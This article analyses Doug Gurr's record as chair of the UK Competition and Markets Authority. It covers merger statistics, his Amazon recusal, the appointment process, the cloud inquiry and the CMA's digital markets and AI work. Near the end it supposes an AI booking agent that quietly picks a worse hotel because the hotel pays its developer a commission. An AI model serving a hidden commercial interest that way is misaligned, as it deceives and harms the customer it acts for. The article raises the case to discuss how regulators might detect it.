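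He brought up open banking in reply to Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP who used to work for the financial technology trade body. She said the UK industry ranked third in the world for inward investment, behind China and the US, with the same British courts, skills and capital as every other sector. She asked why, if the UK's general conditions put investors off, they had not done so in financial technology. Gurr said open banking was one cause of the industry's success, but Griffiths doubted it was the main one.

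Even so, it is his best example, and it weighs against lighter regulation. The CMA helped those start-ups by forcing powerful companies to give up an advantage, not by approving something faster. The companies would have been unlikely to give it up on their own.

### Does predictable mean lenient?

Yang asked Gurr whether he was confusing stable regulation with less enforcement. He said no, and explained that the number of merger cases depends largely on how many deals companies make. He told another MP, Sarah Edwards, that the same law can have very different effects depending on how well a regulator applies it, so the CMA can work faster without becoming weaker.

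Many of the questions were about blocked mergers. Gurr said the CMA had blocked one in 2024, none in 2025 and one so far in 2026, but the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) lists none in 2024 and one in 2025. The mismatch probably comes from Spreadex's purchase of a rival sports betting firm, Sporting Index. The CMA blocked it in 2024, a tribunal sent the case back, and the CMA blocked it again. The 2026 case was Aramark's purchase of Entier, which supplies catering to offshore platforms.

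Either way, as Gurr said, the numbers are too small to prove much. If the CMA blocked an average of one merger a year, it would block none in more than a third of years by chance alone.

The wider figures are harder for him to explain. Compass Lexecon counted eight deals in 2025 that the CMA cleared only with remedies or after an in-depth review, the lowest number in 20 years. It concluded that a lack of merger activity was not the reason. Consultancies have an interest in the CMA opening more merger investigations because they earn money from them, but Macfarlanes' figures show a similar trend. In the year to March 2026, companies sent the CMA a record 217 informal briefings about their deals. The CMA itself initiated only nine of the 32 formal reviews it completed that year, compared with 26 of 41 the year before.

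Some of the change predates Gurr. The CMA opened formal investigations into 56 of the 848 mergers it considered in 2023, or 6.6%. This share fell to 3.7% in 2024, before he arrived, and rose to 4.4% in 2025. Still, Yang had a point, because part of what companies can now predict about the CMA is that it probably won't intervene in their deal.

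## What do his critics object to, and what does the CMA's record show?

Gurr's critics object to his past at Amazon, his closeness to ministers and the CMA's caution towards the largest technology firms. The complaint about caution has the most evidence, although the CMA took a harder line as 2026 went on.

### The Amazon question

At the hearing on 24 February 2026, Byrne asked Gurr whether he would step aside if the CMA considered giving Amazon strategic market status. "We will take it on a case-by-case basis," Gurr replied. He said all the advice he had received so far was that he had no reason to step aside. Byrne told him the perception would be a problem, and Gurr conceded that it would be "challenging" for him to sit on the committee for such a case.

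Eight days later, in a letter of 4 March, Gurr went further and told MPs he would take no part in the board's coming decision on cloud computing, but maintained that "no actual conflict of interest is capable of arising", Yan reported. He had no shares in Amazon and no formal connection with it, according to MLex's *Gurr to step aside from UK cloud market probe decision* (2026). When the board met on 25 March, its senior independent director, Justin Basini, chaired the discussion instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026).

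The extent of the recusal is less clear. Macfarlanes described it as covering any decision to launch an SMS investigation into Amazon, but the CMA recorded it only for the March decision. The difference matters because the board planned to revisit the cloud market six months later. The CMA doesn't mention on its case page whether Gurr took part in that review.

He also still runs an institution with ties to Amazon. Yan found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the lead sponsor of the Natural History Museum's Urban Nature Project and that a senior AWS executive is a museum trustee. The museum said that Gurr was not involved in securing the partnership and that the prime minister had appointed the trustee. In his application to the CMA, Gurr listed among his achievements raising more than £400 million for museum programmes, including the Urban Nature Project. Both accounts can be true, since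 a director can take credit for a total without negotiating every sponsorship. But when he told MPs he had "no formal connection whatsoever", he was describing his own position, not the museum's.

Recusal cannot settle the wider worry about Gurr's influence as chair. Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College, told Yan that it deals with "narrow conflicts, not broader influence", meaning the chair's effect on priorities and on willingness to intervene. Gurr had led the board for 14 months when he stepped out of the March meeting. He replied to MPs that almost anyone with the experience the job required, in big international digital businesses, would have dealt with regulators. That is fair, but it means ministers made such a conflict likely when they wrote the job description.

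### Appointable, with safeguards

The Business and Trade Committee concluded that Gurr had the "professional competence and independence" to be appointable. It also took what Byrne called the unusual step of adding a chapter of "risk mitigation measures", as he explained to Yan (2026), in *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy*. The committee wanted ministers to:

- state in the strategic steer that growth must not come from market concentration that harms competition or consumers;
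- reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions;
- make clear that they expected rigorous use of the digital markets powers;
- consider requiring Gurr to recuse himself from any decision on designating Amazon;
- look again at whether two days a week was enough for the job.

None of this was binding. Macfarlanes saw little prospect of a change to the steer, because governments generally issue only one in each Parliament.

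The committee also said that giving MPs only one candidate to consider was "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process". Twenty-seven people had applied. Basini sat on the assessment panel, and he and Gurr had worked together on the CMA's board. A former CMA employee told Yan that an interim chair has "a huge inside track". None of this proves that a better candidate lost out, and a panel that finds only one suitable person should say so, but a panel made up entirely of outsiders would have made the result easier to trust.

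The Department for Business and Trade rejected the criticisms. It praised Gurr's experience in several sectors and said the government had reaffirmed the CMA's independence. The department declined to say whether he was the only candidate considered, according to openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here*.

Two competition specialists were harsher than the MPs. Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, told openDemocracy that the appointment was "very positive" for Big Tech and less so for "everybody else". She thought putting someone from Big Tech in charge of policing it moved the UK towards "government capture". Tim Cowen, who chairs the antitrust practice at the law firm Preiskel & Co, called the appointment "a bad look" and the selection process "bizarre". He asked why a former Amazon executive would want the job.

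Gurr had given MPs an answer to that question, saying he saw a chance to improve people's lives. Cowen's question raises suspicion without evidence. Scott Morton's complaint is more specific. She said the CMA had been the best competition authority in the world "up until a few years ago" and no longer tried to block harmful mergers as it once had. But if the decline began a few years ago, it began before Gurr arrived. Amber Darr, a competition law lecturer at Manchester, told Yan that Gurr was more "emblematic" of the government's changes than the cause of them.

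### Would replacing the panel make the CMA less independent?

Gurr says the CMA stays independent as long as ministers set only its priorities and experts decide the cases. He supports replacing the independent panel so that those experts are accountable through the board.

The opposing argument is that accountability can also expose decision-makers to political pressure. Suppose a minister publicly welcomes a foreign company's plan to buy a British rival. Today the minister can press the CMA's chair, but the chair is legally barred from influencing the panel. Under a system like the one for digital markets, the people deciding the case would have to take account of guidance from the board, whose chair would know that ministers had pushed out his predecessor. This could affect the result even if nobody gave an improper order.

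The MP Charlie Maynard told Gurr that three large law firms, Linklaters, Slaughter and May and Ashurst, had questioned the change, and said that it would allow more government influence. ukcivilservant, who blogs about the civil service, argues in *The Government has Undermined the UK's Principal Competition Authority* that the CMA needs unusual independence because the world's largest companies lobby it constantly. The blogger adds that this pressure has grown since Brexit because the European Commission used to handle the largest cases.

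Gurr has a point about accountability, but Parliament could fix the problem without abolishing the panel. It could require panel members to take account of the steer and explain publicly how they had done so. Another option, proposed at a roundtable organised by the legal research institute BIICL, is for the non-executive directors to decide which investigations to open, while the chief executive stays out of the first phase and chairs the second. Other participants thought the whole administrative model was out of date.

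The CMA did resist one increase in ministers' power. According to Macfarlanes, on 10 March it backed most of the government's proposals but opposed requiring ministers' approval for changes to its main guidance. The objection was important because guidance affects every later case.

### Why Kip Meek left

The cloud inquiry is a recent case in which the board chose a different course from the one independent experts recommended. In July 2025 the group that ran the inquiry, chaired by Kip Meek, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, and recommended that the board prioritise SMS investigations of both. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* points out that the group could have imposed remedies itself. The group instead left the matter to the board and its newer powers.

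Meek left the CMA in January 2026, about a year before his term was due to end. He told the newsletter The Morning Intelligence that he had been concerned at the time that the CMA was taking too long to act on the report. "I'm still concerned that the pace is going slowly," he added, a remark also quoted in City AM's *CMA must act now to fix Britain’s broken cloud market*. Network World's *Lack of regulatory action on hyperscaler dominance prompts inquiry chair to quit* (2026) reported that he had resigned in protest, but the words it quoted from him don't go that far. Yan wrote that Meek had also confirmed fears about the CMA's independence but did not quote him on that, so frustration with the pace is the better-documented reason.

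On 31 March the CMA announced that it would not open an SMS investigation into either company's cloud services. The board listed the government's strategic steer among the factors it had considered. It had also received new promises from both companies, which the inquiry group had not been able to weigh. Gurr had recused himself, so the decision cannot be attributed to his vote.

### Has the CMA used its powers over big technology firms?

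Gurr told MPs in February that the CMA had made "full use" of its digital markets powers. That was an exaggeration, because the CMA had designated Google and Apple but had not yet imposed a binding rule on either. Its record since the first designations follows.

| Date | What the CMA did | Binding rule? | Gurr's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Designated Google in search, and Google and Apple in mobile platforms | No, but it could now impose them | Not on the case committees |
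| February 2026 | Proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on mobile platforms | No | Defended the approach to MPs |
| 31 March 2026 | Announced no SMS investigation of cloud services, but one of Microsoft's business software | No | Recused |
| June 2026 | Set rules for Google on publishers' content | Yes | Not known |
| 16 October 2026 | Proposed to designate Microsoft's business software, and said more could be done on cloud | No | Not known |

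The membership of the committees that handle individual cases sometimes changes. *CMA names new subcommittee member on Google mobile case after steering consultation* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Katie Kapernaros replaced Martin Coleman on the committee for Google's mobile platform in August. Gurr said in February that he had never sat on such a committee, so his statement does not cover the later decisions.

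Gurr prefers voluntary commitments because companies can put them into effect within months, while court cases can last for years. He also likes their focus on outcomes. He argues that if a regulator bans one practice, the same problem often "bubbles up somewhere else", whereas with commitments the CMA can watch whether customers are better off and impose a binding rule if they aren't.

Gurr took the lack of appeals against designation as a sign that companies see the UK as a place for a "sensible grown-up conversation". But companies also have less reason to appeal a designation that has not yet forced them to change anything.

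### What the cloud promises achieved

The cloud promises are a good test of Gurr's argument. A company leaving Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud may have to pay an egress fee for moving its data out. In March both firms agreed to waive these fees for UK customers for at least 180 days while they switch, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers regularly move data between rival clouds, and to connect their data centres directly.

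Amazon and Microsoft said they would write the new terms on fees into their UK contracts. Customers could then sue if either firm broke the terms, which makes them stronger than an ordinary promise to a regulator. Byrne's objection to the Apple and Google commitments therefore does not apply to this part of the cloud deal.

The CMA deserves only some of the credit, because European law had already pushed both companies in this direction. In September 2025, Microsoft had capped its standard charges for moving data between clouds at cost, in line with the EU's Data Act. The March deal extended that cap to Microsoft's premium network and gave customers a contractual right to it.

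Voluntary talks seem to have worked best where the companies had least to lose, and the CMA made no such progress on licensing. The inquiry had found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some key software than it charges customers of its own cloud, which makes it more expensive to run Microsoft's software on a rival's cloud. By March the board had seen no material progress, which was one reason it decided to investigate Microsoft's business software.

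The CMA's timetable offers a check on Gurr's argument about speed. Its investigation of Google's search business took about nine months, and the binding rules on publishers' content came eight months later. At that pace, a cloud investigation opened in March 2026 might not have produced its first binding rule until August 2027, whereas customers got some cheaper data transfers almost at once without an investigation.

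But if the cloud promises fail, the CMA cannot impose binding rules straight away, as it could on Apple and Google. It would first have to investigate Amazon and Microsoft and designate them as having strategic market status in cloud services. If it started in December 2026 and kept to the same timetable, it could impose a binding rule around May 2028. The board could have shortened that wait by opening an investigation in March while it negotiated, which would also have given the companies more reason to make concessions.

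By 16 October the CMA had concluded that further steps could improve choice for cloud customers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November, 16 months after the inquiry had reported, it asked developers for evidence about how cloud systems control users' access and how developers use Kubernetes, a common tool for running software across many machines. The critics were right about the pace, even though the CMA kept working on the problem.

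### Fewer staff, and a different route to growth

The CMA originally planned to have 200 people in the unit that runs the digital markets regime. Macfarlanes reported that the unit had 62, down 16% since January 2025. Even before that fall, it was well under half its planned size. Meanwhile its workload grew, because the CMA had to monitor the commitments and keep track of Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services.

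Gurr inherited a budgeting error that led to a 10% cut in staff across the CMA. He told MPs that better tools could help, and that managers should ask whether 10 people could achieve 80% of what 20 would. That may work for sorting documents, but it seems less likely to work in a dispute with Microsoft, where the missing 20% might be the technical evidence the case depends on.

He also said the CMA returned £24 to the economy for every pound spent on it. This is an average, so it doesn't show what one more employee would add. But if spending on extra staff returned even a tenth as much, it would pay for itself. Gurr acknowledged that the figure could justify a much bigger CMA but said he did not want to ask for more taxpayers' money.

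The think tank IPPR says that stronger enforcement would raise growth. A company that faces little competition has less reason to improve its products and can charge more, which leaves its customers less to invest. Cloud services are a plausible example. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, told Network World that weak competition was costing the UK about £500 million. Part of that sum would be a transfer from cloud companies to their customers, so lower prices would not turn all of it into investment. But those customers include start-ups that spend heavily on computing.

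Gurr agrees that competition drives growth, but he worries more than IPPR does that slow or unpredictable enforcement will put investors off. Promoting competition and reassuring investors conflict less often than one might think from this disagreement. With a clear rule on software licensing, for instance, Microsoft's rivals would know what they would have to pay and could plan investments more easily.

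### What the CMA has done about AI

The Microsoft investigation may turn out to be the CMA's most important action on AI. Microsoft is adding its Copilot assistant to programs that most British businesses already use. If a rival's assistant cannot work properly with a company's documents, email and calendar, the company may choose Copilot even when the rival is better. The board said it wanted businesses to be able to "mix-and-match" AI software from different suppliers. It acted while companies were still choosing their tools, which is better than waiting until one supplier has won. Gurr had no part in the decision, because he had stepped out of the meeting where the board made it.

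The board also hopes AI will weaken the hold of the big cloud companies. It expects coding agents to reduce the work of moving software from one cloud to another, "at least to a degree". That seems reasonable, since rewriting code is a large part of the work of switching, but agents cannot remove high licence fees.

In June the CMA ordered Google to improve how it credits sources in AI search and to give publishers a way to opt out, according to an Indian Express headline listed in NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. This matters to news sites because a reader who gets a full answer from Google may never visit the site that supplied it. Newspaper publishers also want payment. In February the MP John Cooper complained that the CMA had put off the question of payment by at least a year.

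The CMA's proposals for Google's choice screens, the menus where people pick a search service, also cover AI assistants. A place on the menu could help a new assistant find users who would otherwise stay with Google by default.

The CMA has relied on consumer law to deal with AI agents. In its March 2026 guidance, it explained that businesses using agents must follow the same rules as any other business. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated the point the same day. Companies must give people clear information, leave out nothing important and offer fair terms. Eight days earlier, the CMA and the regulators for data protection, finance and communications had written jointly to ministers about developing such agents responsibly.

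This approach fits Gurr's statement to MPs that consumer protection was the area where he most wanted to see "more energy". It also avoids the delay of the digital markets regime, because consumer law applies to a new product from its first day, and it covers small companies as well as large ones. But breaches are hard to detect. If an agent books a worse hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission, the customer sees only the booking and doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The CMA would have to test the agents itself by giving them the same task many times and comparing their choices with the best offers available.
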